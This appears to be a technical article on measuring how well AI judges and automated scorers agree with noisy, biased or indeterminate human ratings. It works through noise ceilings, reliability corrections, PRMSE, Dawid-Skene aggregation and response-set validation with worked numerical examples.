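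| Rater or scorer | Correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|
| Average over individual raters | 0.62 |
| Median rater | 0.73 |
| Language model alone | 0.77 |
| Rater at the 75th percentile | 0.80 |
| Automated scorer | 0.82 |
| Best rater | 0.88 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.99 |

The scorer was closer to the consensus than 81% of the raters. Uehara describes this as beating the "single-human ceiling" of 0.62, but that figure is an average over raters, and many of them exceeded it. The median is much higher than the average, so a minority of raters must have agreed poorly with everyone else. The median is therefore a higher standard, and the scorer met it too.

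Correcting for the remaining rater error raises the scorer's correlation only from 0.82 to 0.83, so the scorer's own error accounts for almost all of the gap between 0.82 and a perfect correlation. With one rater per speaker, the same scorer's expected correlation would be 0.83 × √0.37, or about 0.50. Dividing by √0.37 would recover the 0.83.

With 130 speakers, the scorer's true correlation could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.87. When Uehara used a different method to separate the learner's voice from the interviewer's, the correlation was about 0.78, which is below that of the rater at the 75th percentile. The evidence that the scorer outperforms a typical rater is fairly strong, but its exact rank among the raters is uncertain.

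### The typical rater and the perfect predictor

Researchers use "ceiling" for both the typical rater's correlation and the perfect predictor's. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, calculated both. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a certain physical attribute, such as a chiseled jawline. They then asked sixteen language models the same questions and compared the models' answers with the average human ratings.

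Wan and colleagues estimated the typical rater's correlation with a leave-one-out comparison, averaging each person's correlation with the mean rating of everyone else. They used the square root of ICC(1,k) as the correlation for a perfect predictor. Only the perfect predictor's correlation is a limit. A model can exceed the typical rater's correlation just by making smaller random errors than one person does, and many of the models they tested were around or above that level.

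The two standards can differ greatly. The table compares them in four datasets, including the English learners' essays that Uto analyzed. The typical-rater figures for words and images are calculated from the published reliabilities.

| What people rated | Raters averaged | Reliability of one rating | Typical rater | Perfect predictor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of speech | 80 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
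| Meanings of words shown alone | 8 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Authenticity of images | 25 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Learners' essays | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The image model's correlation is nearly three times the typical rater's but well below the perfect predictor's. A developer choosing between the model and one person would prefer the model, though it still has considerable room to improve. Kolling and colleagues describe reaching the noise ceiling as "human-level agreement", but for words shown alone, one person would reach only about 63% of the ceiling, a level their models had already surpassed.

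Differences in reliability also affect comparisons between groups of items. Wan and colleagues found that ratings were most reliable for women and least reliable for non-binary people. They report that the models aligned least well with ratings for men, but their detailed table shows the lowest correlation for non-binary people in all nine models it covers, including GPT-4o. Some of this gap would exist even if the models predicted the true scores equally well for all three groups, because the noise ceiling is lowest for non-binary people.

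A model's observed correlation can occasionally exceed the noise ceiling, which is the correlation expected of a perfect predictor. The formula gives the expected value over an unlimited number of items, but in a small sample the raters' errors may happen to match the model's predictions. With 50 items and a noise ceiling of 0.80, a perfect predictor could easily have an observed correlation of 0.67 or 0.88. The estimate of the ceiling also varies from sample to sample. On a large test set, a correlation well above the noise ceiling is a warning sign, just as an accuracy well above the accuracy ceiling is.

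### When the judge's own unreliability belongs in the formula

AI judges can also be unreliable, since many give different scores when they grade the same response again. Spearman's full formula corrects for errors on both sides:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r(M,X)}{\sqrt{\rho_M\,\rho_X}}$$

Here ρ_X is the reliability of the human ratings and ρ_M is the judge's reliability, estimated from the correlation between repeated runs. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the judge's average over many runs would follow the true human scores.

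Re Depaolini and Hasson included the model's reliability when they calculated a ceiling, the highest correlation with the human averages expected of a single trained model. They trained ten versions of each of six image models, changing the random starting point and the selection of training images. The average correlation between versions' predictions ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across the six models. Including this variation lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

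Whether a researcher should correct for the judge's inconsistency depends on how developers will use the judge. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.50 with human ratings, the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, and scores from two runs of the judge correlate at 0.50. Correcting only for human error gives 0.63, which is the right figure for a developer who will run the judge once per response. Correcting for both gives 0.88. A developer could approach 0.88 by averaging the scores from many runs, and averaging ten would give about 0.84. Reporting 0.88 for a judge that runs only once per response would hide errors that affect its scores.

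A judge can also be reliable but wrong. One of the image models had a correlation of 0.91 between its versions but only 0.51 with the human ratings. Averaging more versions of that model would barely have raised its correlation with the human ratings.

### Comparing judges across datasets with PRMSE

A correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), a measure from educational testing, takes this into account and also corrects for rater error. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend it for comparing systems tested on ratings of different quality. The authors work at ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL English test. PRMSE shows how much better a judge's scores M predict the true scores than a constant guess at their average would:

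$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(M,T)}{\text{var}(T)}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the true scores. A perfect judge has a PRMSE of 1, and one that does no better than the constant guess has a PRMSE of 0.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two ratings per response are enough to estimate both parts of the formula. Subtracting one rating, H₁, from the other, H₂, removes the true score and leaves only the raters' errors. With independent errors of equal variance, the average squared difference is twice the error variance of one rater. For N responses, the estimated error variance is therefore

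$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(H_{1i} - H_{2i})^2$$

The average of the two ratings has half this error variance, σₑ²/2. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's evaluation software, describes the remaining steps. Subtracting σₑ²/2 from the variance of the averaged ratings gives var(T), and subtracting it from the judge's mean squared error against those averages gives MSE(M,T).

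For example, suppose the average squared difference between two raters is 0.8, which makes σₑ² equal to 0.4. If the averaged ratings have a variance of 0.8 and the judge's mean squared error against them is 0.35, the estimates are:

- var(T) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- MSE(M,T) = 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15
- PRMSE = 1 − 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.75

R², the usual measure without the correction, would be 1 − 0.35 / 0.8, or 0.56.

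Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They simulated four groups of raters, with inter-rater correlations of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80, and evaluated the same automated scores against pairs of raters from each group. The automated scores had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores.

| Measure | Range across pairs of raters |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the average of two ratings | 0.69 to 0.86 |
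| R² with the average of two ratings | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| PRMSE | 0.76 to 0.82 |

The attenuation formula explains the range of correlations. The system's correlation with the true scores was 0.91. The average score from two of the noisiest raters has a reliability of 0.57, so the system's expected correlation with that average is 0.91 × √0.57, or 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the most consistent raters.

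Comparing the system with human agreement didn't solve the problem. The system's correlation with human ratings exceeded the correlation between two raters by 0.05 to 0.30, even though its scores never changed. Noisier raters make a system look further ahead of people. Loukina and colleagues then evaluated 25 systems of varying quality against different pairs of raters. This comparison ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones, while PRMSE ranked the systems correctly.

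This advantage applies only to comparisons across different sets of ratings. When several judges are compared with the same raters on the same responses, correcting for rater error changes the judges' correlations but not their ranking.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, separate PRMSE into three parts:

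$$\text{PRMSE} = r(M,T)^2 - \frac{(\mu_M-\mu_T)^2}{\text{var}(T)} - \frac{(\sigma_M - r(M,T)\,\sigma_T)^2}{\text{var}(T)}$$

The μ terms are averages and the σ terms are standard deviations. The first part raises PRMSE when the judge's scores follow the true scores, and the other two lower it when the judge's average or spread is wrong. A judge that ranks every response perfectly but scores each one a standard deviation too high has a correlation of 1 and a PRMSE of 0. A developer who only needs a ranking can ignore that error, but it matters if responses must reach a fixed score to pass.

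Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum for PRMSE when there is no other evidence to support the automated scores. They base this on experiments in which they altered the scores for a single item in an English test. This threshold is a reasonable starting point for similar tests, but there is little reason to expect it to suit AI judges in general.

### Where the correction fails

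If the reliability estimate is too low, dividing by it can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible for true scores. PRMSE can exceed 1 for the same reason. In one of Loukina and colleagues' simulations, with only 100 double-rated responses and low agreement, some values were around 1.6. They recommend having two people rate at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, whatever the size of the dataset, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. Many human checks of AI judges use 50 to 400 items, too few for a dependable correction.

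Suppose two people rate 50 responses and their ratings correlate at 0.40. The true reliability could plausibly be between 0.14 and 0.61. A judge with an observed correlation of 0.50 would then have a corrected correlation between 0.64 and 1.35, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.50.

Collecting more responses doesn't make up for having too few raters. Two people may be unusually consistent or careless, so their correlation may be a poor estimate of the correlation in the wider pool. Among the 80 raters in Uehara's study, the average correlation between two raters was 0.39, but the gap between the average and median raters shows how much they differed. A team that hired only two of them could have got a very different estimate.

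Correlated errors can also push a corrected value above 1, even with plenty of data. The 25 raters in the image dataset scored each image for both quality and authenticity. The average ratings for the two correlated at 0.84, with reliabilities of 0.76 for quality and 0.67 for authenticity. The full correction gives 0.84 / √(0.76 × 0.67), or 1.18. This probably happened because the same people gave both ratings. Someone who happened to like an image may have rated it too highly on both scales, and the formula assumes that such errors are unrelated.

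Errors that all the raters share are the hardest to detect, because they raise agreement and therefore count as true signal. Suppose true quality contributes 0.6 to the variance of ratings, a shared preference for long answers contributes 0.2, and individual errors contribute the remaining 0.2. If length is unrelated to quality, two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.80. With enough raters, the reliability of their average approaches 1, and so does the noise ceiling.

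A judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would have a correlation of √(0.6 / 0.8), or 0.87, with that average, while a judge that shared the raters' preference for long answers could reach 1. Uto warns that biases shared by raters can make the estimated ceiling too high for an ideal model to reach.

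## Correcting agreement on categories for label noise

When a judge labels answers right or wrong, or picks response A or B, researchers can correct its measured score S by solving the earlier accuracy formula for the judge's true accuracy a, where e is the annotators' error rate:

$$a = \frac{S-e}{1-2e}$$

Suppose a judge matches single annotators on 78% of items, and each annotator mislabels 10.6%. The judge's estimated accuracy is (0.78 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.212), or about 85.5%.

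Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies sampling error. With 400 items, the observed 78% is compatible with a true agreement rate of 74% to 82%, so the corrected accuracy could be from 80% to 91%, even if we know the annotators' error rate exactly.

The result depends heavily on that error rate. The same 78% becomes 81% if annotators err on 5% of items, 90% if they err on 15%, and 100% if they err on 22%. Choi and colleagues point out that one noisy label per item is generally not enough to determine accuracy when the labels' reliability is unknown. Leaving chance variation aside, the KoAGE judge's 81.3% agreement with a single expert could mean a true accuracy of 81.3% if the expert made no errors, or 100% if the expert was wrong on 18.7% of items.

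### Separate error rates for each label

When annotators err more often on one label than on the other, the correction needs the two rates that Choi and colleagues use: s_H, the share of truly positive items that annotators label positive, and α_H, the share of truly negative items that they also label positive. If a share θ of the items is truly positive, annotators label a share r as positive:

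$$r = s_H\theta + \alpha_H(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{r-\alpha_H}{s_H-\alpha_H}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In the earlier example, 10% of messages leak private information, and annotators miss 30% of the leaks and wrongly flag 2% of the other messages. So they flag 8.8% of all messages, and the formula recovers the true rate: (0.088 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.10.

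A judge has its own two rates, s for the leaks it catches and α_v for the harmless messages it wrongly flags. If its errors are independent of the annotators' errors among messages of the same true type, then

$$P(\text{both flag}) = s_H\,s\theta + \alpha_H\,\alpha_v(1-\theta)$$

$$P(\text{only the judge flags}) = (1-s_H)\,s\theta + (1-\alpha_H)\,\alpha_v(1-\theta)$$

Researchers can observe both probabilities and solve for the judge's rates. Suppose the judge and the annotators both flag 6.39% of messages, and the judge alone flags another 7.11%. Measured against the human labels, the judge seems to catch 73% of leaks and flag 7.8% of harmless messages. Solving the equations shows that it actually catches 90% of leaks and flags 5% of harmless messages.

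Developers need both rates to estimate how often a model is right from the judge's verdicts. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions with known answers. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. But measuring Claude's error rates well enough to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers directly. Using a judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, because many judges accepted too many wrong answers.

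### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to measure annotators' error rates is to have experts check a random sample of all their labels, not just the disputed ones. The sample has to be fairly large. If experts check 100 items and find that 10.6% of the labels are wrong, the corrected accuracy is still uncertain by about 5 points either way, no matter how many other items the judge is tested on.

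Repeated labels are a cheaper way to estimate annotators' error rate. If two annotators err independently and equally often on every item, 81% agreement implies that each is wrong 10.6% of the time. But the same 81% would also arise if annotators always agreed on 62% of items and chose between two labels at random on the other 38%. Correcting a judge's score with the 10.6% error rate would then make no sense. A judge that matched 78% of the labels would be right on about 95% of the items where annotators always agree, and the�other items would have no right label.

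With three or more annotators, researchers can estimate a separate error rate for each person by using a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe it as estimating the hidden true labels together with a confusion matrix for each annotator. The matrix records how often that person gives each label to items of each true type. The calculation usually starts from the vote shares and alternates between two steps:

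1. Use the current error rates to calculate, for every item, how probable each label is to be the true one.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to re-estimate each annotator's error rates and how common each true label is.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the current estimates are 95% accuracy for one annotator and 70% for each of two others, with both labels equally common. The first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. The odds of A are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1, so A has a 78% chance of being correct even though the majority chose B. In the next step, the item counts as 0.78 of an error for each of the two annotators who chose B and 0.22 of an error for the one who chose A.

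The model can do this without an answer key because accurate annotators agree with others more often. In this example, the best annotator agrees with each of the other two 68% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 58% of the time. If errors are independent and equally common for both labels, and annotators do better than chance, only one set of error rates fits these figures. Researchers can estimate the judge's error rate in the same way by including the judge as another annotator.

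Hard items cause many annotators to make errors together, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) therefore adds each item's difficulty to the model and tests the result on dental X-rays and on judgments about whether one sentence implies another.

A shared bias is harder to correct. If two of three annotators always prefer the longer response, they will often agree, and the model may estimate that they are more accurate than the third. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods assuming independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when annotators share a persistent bias. For example, if five judges are each right 80% of the time and all endorse a label that started with even odds, a method assuming independence gives the label a 99.9% chance of being correct. If all five judges just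 followed response length, their verdicts would provide no more evidence than one.

### When judge and annotator make the same mistakes

The accuracy correction also depends on independence. With two possible labels, a judge and an annotator agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's error rate is j, the annotator's is e, and both are wrong on a share b of the items, their agreement is

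$$S = 1 - e - j + 2b$$

For the judge with 85.5% accuracy, j is 14.5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.145 × 0.106, or about 1.5% of items, which gives the 78% agreement in the first example. The table shows what happens when the errors coincide more or less often while the judge's true accuracy stays at 85.5%.

| Items that both get wrong | Agreement | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
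| 0% | 74.9% | 81.6% |
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 78.0% | 85.5% |
| 3% | 80.9% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| 7% | 88.9% | 99.4% |

With a joint error rate of 5%, the judge agrees with the annotator on about 85% of items, which happens to be close to the judge's true accuracy. The correction raises the estimate to 94%, much further from the truth. In this example, the corrected figure is closer than raw agreement only if the joint error rate is below about 3.2%, which means the judge repeats less than about 30% of the annotator's errors.

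Raw agreement equals true accuracy when the judge repeats exactly half of the annotator's errors (b = e/2). Label noise lowers the judge's score when the judge repeats fewer than half and raises it when the judge repeats more.

A sample of trusted labels lets researchers measure this overlap instead of assuming it. Rearranging the formula gives the judge's accuracy, 1 − j, without any assumption of independence:

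$$a = S + e - 2b$$

If S is 84.9%, e is 10.6% and b is 5%, this gives 85.5%. The approach resembles prediction-powered inference, which Choi and colleagues describe as using a small labeled sample to correct estimates based on many model predictions.

Adding ordinary labels to expert ones may improve precision only slightly, though. If experts check 200 items, scoring the judge on those items alone estimates its accuracy to within about 5 points. Adding an unlimited number of ordinary labels narrows this margin only to about 4.5 points when annotators err on 10.6% of items. If they erred on only 3% of items and the judge were equally accurate, the margin would fall to about 2.4 points or less. A team that can get trusted labels may therefore do nearly as well by testing the judge on those alone.

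### Evidence of shared mistakes

People tend to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including authoritative and cautious ones. Crowd workers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

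The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in those written without style instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels were not a neutral standard, but a few slips by crowd workers seem unlikely to explain this pattern.

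A separate group rated the texts' overall quality, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues note that assertive texts may actually be better, so the correlation is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors.

The study did not include AI judges, but a reward model trained on such labels could easily learn to favor a confident tone. It would then repeat the annotators' mistakes when tested against labels from the same pool. Length could have a similar effect. Labels from annotators who liked longer answers would have made GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which tended to pad their answers, look better than they were.

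Nahum and colleagues' audit provides more direct evidence of errors shared by a judge and the gold labels. The small model repeated more than half of the label errors (about 60%), so the formula correctly predicts that its score would fall once the experts corrected them.

Judges also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges contradicted the gold label on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper estimates that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and the correlation was stronger among highly accurate judges.

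Wrong gold labels could account for part of this. If a gold label is wrong, accurate judges will all contradict it and appear to have made the same mistake. Land and Bikel found wrong labels on most of the items that nearly every model contradicted. Label errors probably don't explain everything in the nine-judge study, because about half of the unanimous errors came from overusing one label, "contradiction". But correlations measured against noisy labels are likely to overstate how often accurate judges are wrong together.

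Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between judges when combining their votes. Correlations between judges don't measure how much a judge's errors overlap with human errors, which is the important quantity when checking a judge against people.

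### Removing annotators' inconsistency

The accuracy correction treats every departure from the right label as an error, but some departures may be opinions that an annotator would repeat. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to remove only inconsistency and keep stable opinions. It compares a classifier with each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labeled the item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

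The method first estimates p_flip, the chance that a recorded label differs from the annotator's primary label. If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated items with two possible labels, then

$$p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

This is the formula for an annotator's error rate, but it uses one person's agreement with themselves instead of agreement between two people. The researchers calculated p_flip separately for groups of items with similar levels of disagreement, since people are more likely to change their labels on contested items.

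They then adjusted the votes on each item. If a share p of annotators chose a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is

$$p^* = \frac{p-p_{\text{flip}}}{1-2p_{\text{flip}}}$$

On one group of contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p_flip was about 0.176. For a comment in this group that 60% of annotators called toxic, the adjusted split is about 65 to 35. If p_flip is larger than the minority's share, the method assigns everyone the majority label. The researchers then drew ten labels per item from the adjusted shares and scored the classifier against all of them.

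They applied the method to Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments, which included about 100,000 repeated labels. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

The paper's abstract describes a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two scores belong to different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against the usual combined labels. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 0.73 against individual annotators' primary labels. The researchers also tested a real model, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

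Removing inconsistency raised scores. The table shows results for classifiers that always predict the majority label, so they would score 100%, or a ROC AUC of 1, against majority labels.

| Task and measure | Against individual labels as recorded | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
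| Meanings of words (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in images (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The large drop for toxic comments comes from replacing one majority label with many individual labels. When two people label a comment in opposite ways, a classifier that gives one verdict per comment can't match both labels.

The exact adjustment is uncertain. The best possible score on toxic comments rose from 0.734 to 0.806 when Gordon and colleagues estimated p_flip by predicting each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators instead of using repeated labels. They also checked the method on comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, where it brought ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the value calculated from each person's most frequent label.

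The method can also underrate a classifier. Someone who is unsure between two labels might accept either, but the classifier gets credit only for matching the primary one.

The same idea applies to judges that choose between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which makes p_flip about 0.154. Using this in place of e in the accuracy correction raises the language-model judge's accuracy from 59.6% to about 64%, and the trained reward model's from 72.8% to about 83%. These are rough estimates of how often each would match people's stable preferences, because the repeat rate is uncertain.

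### Why some corrections raise scores and others lower them

The accuracy correction estimates how often a judge gives the right label, while the disagreement deconvolution estimates how often it matches individual annotators' stable opinions. For the judge that matches single annotators 78% of the time, both methods give 85.5% if every annotator error is a momentary slip. If every annotator would give the same label when asked again, there is no inconsistency to remove, and the deconvolution leaves the score at 78%.

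Whether a correction appears to raise or lower a score also depends on which labels were used first. Scores against majority labels are usually higher than scores against individuals' labels, so switching from majority to individual labels looks like a loss. Similarly, in dermatology, Stutz et al. (2023) found that combining experts' uncertain diagnoses into a single label made AI systems look better than they were.

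If a right answer exists, noise-corrected accuracy is the more useful measure for a medical AI system that detects a disease, because the system must give the right diagnosis. Developers of a filter that removes offensive comments may care more about how many readers would agree with its decisions.

The discrepancy ratio compares a model's disagreement with people to people's disagreement with each other. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Discrepancy Ratio* for tasks such as reading medical images, where experts often disagree. For binary labels, it can be computed from summary statistics alone.

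For the judge in the first example, a simple version divides the judge's 22% disagreement with annotators by the annotators' 19% disagreement with each other. The result is 1.16, so the judge disagrees with a typical annotator somewhat more often than another annotator would. A perfect judge would disagree with annotators on 10.6% of items and have a ratio of 0.56.

On two medical-imaging tasks, Lovchinsky and colleagues found that their models did better than the best experts by this measure. But like the alternative annotator test, the ratio rewards a model for predicting the experts' shared mistakes.

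### Unreliable ratings of classroom teaching

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) gives an example in which standard measures hid both poor labels and poor models. Sixty-three trained experts watched videos of math lessons from about 300 elementary school classrooms and rated 13 aspects of the teaching, such as the quality of the teacher's explanations. The accuracy formulas don't apply directly because these are graded ratings rather than right-or-wrong labels, but the underlying problem is the same.

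The experts had passed certification exams and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent. Even so, the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same lesson ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect being rated.

Hardy trained several small language models to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. On all 13 aspects, these models correlated more strongly with a randomly chosen expert than another expert did, so they were better than human by the usual standard.

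Hardy then tested whether the ratings captured lasting differences between teachers. For the quality of explanations, these differences accounted for about 15% of the relevant variation in the experts' ratings and none in the models' ratings. The models had apparently learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings without measuring how well a teacher explains. On the aspect with the lowest correlations, all the models were also biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the highest rating, which probably made it easy for the models to learn an accidental pattern.

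Correcting for rater error was of limited use. In ratings of how teachers respond to students' mistakes, the estimated reliability was 0.13 for the experts and 0.10 for the trained models. Correcting for both multiplies the observed correlation by almost nine, so a small error in the correlation or in either reliability estimate could change the result greatly.

The trained models could still be useful for some aspects. Hardy estimates that one person observing two lessons with the help of several models could give ratings as dependable as those of two people each observing five. GPT models given only instructions did much worse. Their correlations with the experts were between 0.04 and 0.12 on the four aspects tested, and combining their ratings with a person's would have made the result less reliable.

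*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), a follow-up using the same classroom data, compared ratings from 16 language models with the expert ratings and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to the experts' ratings. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and requiring the models to agree unanimously made the match with learning worse.

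The learning estimates are noisy and cover a whole school year, while the models read part of one lesson, so even good ratings would be only weakly related to them. However, the models' ratings were often negatively related to learning. Random noise would weaken a positive relationship but would not be expected to reverse it, so a shared bias is a more likely explanation.

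## When there is no single right label

Correcting a judge's score for label noise makes sense only if each item has a right label, and many of the questions developers give judges may not have one. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, 40% prefer the long one, and none of them would change their minds if asked again next week. The noise formulas would treat the 40% as mistaken. Such an item is indeterminate, meaning more than one label is defensible.

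The accuracy ceiling still applies to such items, because a judge that gives one verdict per pair can agree with at most 60% of these people. But the annotators' error rate and the judge's corrected accuracy are no longer meaningful, because these items have no true label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the same distinction between recovering a true label, which is the purpose of Dawid and Skene's model, and matching the distribution of human labels.

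### Keeping the variation or writing clearer instructions

Plank calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" and avoids the word "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. In one example, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". Annotators could reasonably label this reply as a yes or a no. Plank argues that a majority vote discards this variation, and asks dataset creators to publish every annotator's label.

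Plank also acknowledges that separating variation from error is an unsolved problem. This is the main difficulty with keeping all the labels, because the errors stay in the data too.

The opposing view is that better instructions would remove much of the disagreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* by having 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 gave their personal opinion, another applied a short definition of hate speech, and a third followed detailed guidelines. The last column is calculated from the agreement rates.

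| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Ceiling against one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 74–85% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 73–84% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 94–97% |

The short definition didn't help at all, so a benchmark that defines "helpful" in a sentence probably leaves annotators to apply their own views. Detailed guidelines raised the ceiling considerably, but annotators who follow them report how a policy applies to a post, which may differ from their own opinion of the post.

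A social media company needs labels that follow its policy, while a developer who wants to know which answers users like needs the users' opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate and advise dataset creators to choose one. They also warn that labeling guidelines always have gaps and that the people who write them may overlook minority views.

When annotators are supposed to apply guidelines, a disagreement means that either someone misapplied a rule or the rules are inadequate. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline behind each label, which would make the two cases easier to tell apart. An expert could choose one of the responses in the necklace pair, but that would be a policy decision about length.

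Sometimes the categories seem to be the problem. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an AI judge and an expert sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. On one set of categories, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty comes from fine distinctions between categories. That is plausible, but similar kappas don't show that the judge and the second expert had trouble with the same replies.

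### When raters accept both answers

Suppose two raters compare responses A and B, and both think either could reasonably count as better, but the form allows only one answer. The first rater settles such cases by picking the response listed first, which is A, and the second by picking the shorter one, which is B. The dataset then records a disagreement even though the raters hold the same view. If the form had let them mark every acceptable answer, both would have marked A and B.

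Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge. They call the usual format "forced choice" and the set of all the answers a rater finds acceptable a "response set". Even an unlimited number of forced-choice votes can't reveal the response sets. For example, two groups could both vote 70% yes and 30% no:

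| Group | Accept only yes | Accept both | Accept only no | Vote yes | Would accept yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Flexible, tossing a coin when both are acceptable | 40% | 60% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

A judge that answers yes matches 70% of the votes in either group, but nobody in the flexible group would object to its answer. If a verdict counts as correct whenever the rater would accept it, the accuracy ceiling on this item is 70% for the first group and 100% for the flexible group.

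The same beliefs can also produce opposite gold labels. Suppose 35% of raters accept only "toxic" for a comment, 40% accept only "not toxic", and 25% accept both. If the last group votes "not toxic", that label wins 65% to 35%; if they vote "toxic", that label wins 60% to 40%. With response sets, where raters mark every label they accept, the result is the same either way: 60% accept "toxic" and 65% accept "not toxic".

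Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing these acceptance rates with the judge's. If h_k is the share of people who accept label k, and j_k is the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it, the error on an item is

$$\sum_k (h_k - j_k)^2$$

For the comment above, suppose judge X accepts "toxic" in 55% of its runs and "not toxic" in 70%, while judge Y accepts them in 10% and 95%. X's error is 0.005 and Y's is 0.34. But if X picks "toxic" whenever it finds both labels acceptable, its forced choice is usually "toxic". When the human gold label is "not toxic", Y would then score higher on ordinary agreement, although X's acceptance rates are much closer to people's.

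The researchers tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which included scoring the fluency of summaries and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. A preprint version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the experiments in detail with eight judges.

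For each measure of agreement, the researchers took the judge it ranked first and checked how well that judge did two jobs. One was filtering outputs, where the judge should block the same ones as people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of summaries that are fluent. They compared three kinds of measures:

- Agreement on a single label, such as raw agreement and kappa. These often selected poor judges, even when few people found both labels acceptable.
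- Differences between the distributions of forced choices. The best of these was a version of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalizes a judge heavily for rarely giving a label that many people choose. It did nearly as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.
- Differences between response sets. The squared error above selected the best judges overall.

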